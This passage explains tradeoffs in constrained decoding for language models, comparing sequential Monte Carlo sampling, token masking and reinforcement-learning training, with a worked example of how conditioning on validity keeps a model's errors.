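A user who needs one answer may not want a random draw, even from the correct distribution. If a model gives the best valid answer a probability of 40% after conditioning on the constraint, a perfect sampler returns something else 60% of the time. Lipkin and colleagues suggest returning the most probable text among the particles, or the one that agrees best with the others.

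Training can be a stronger alternative. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to write under a grammar. On two tasks, this model scored higher in a single pass, taking the most probable permitted token at each step, than methods that generated ten texts. On one of those tasks, full sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.236, while an ordinary single pass scored 0.339.

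Conditioning also preserves the model's mistakes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 90% of the time but formats only one in a hundred of those answers correctly. The other 10% of the time it writes an empty answer, which is always valid. About 92% of valid texts are then empty. A mask would do far better if the two kinds of answer start with different tokens and the mask permits both, because the model would still start the right answer 90% of the time and the mask would then force it into the required format. The conditioned distribution is the right target when the model's preferences among valid texts are worth keeping, as in fuzzing, where the variety of inputs matters, but a poor one when validity mostly reflects how easy an answer is to format.
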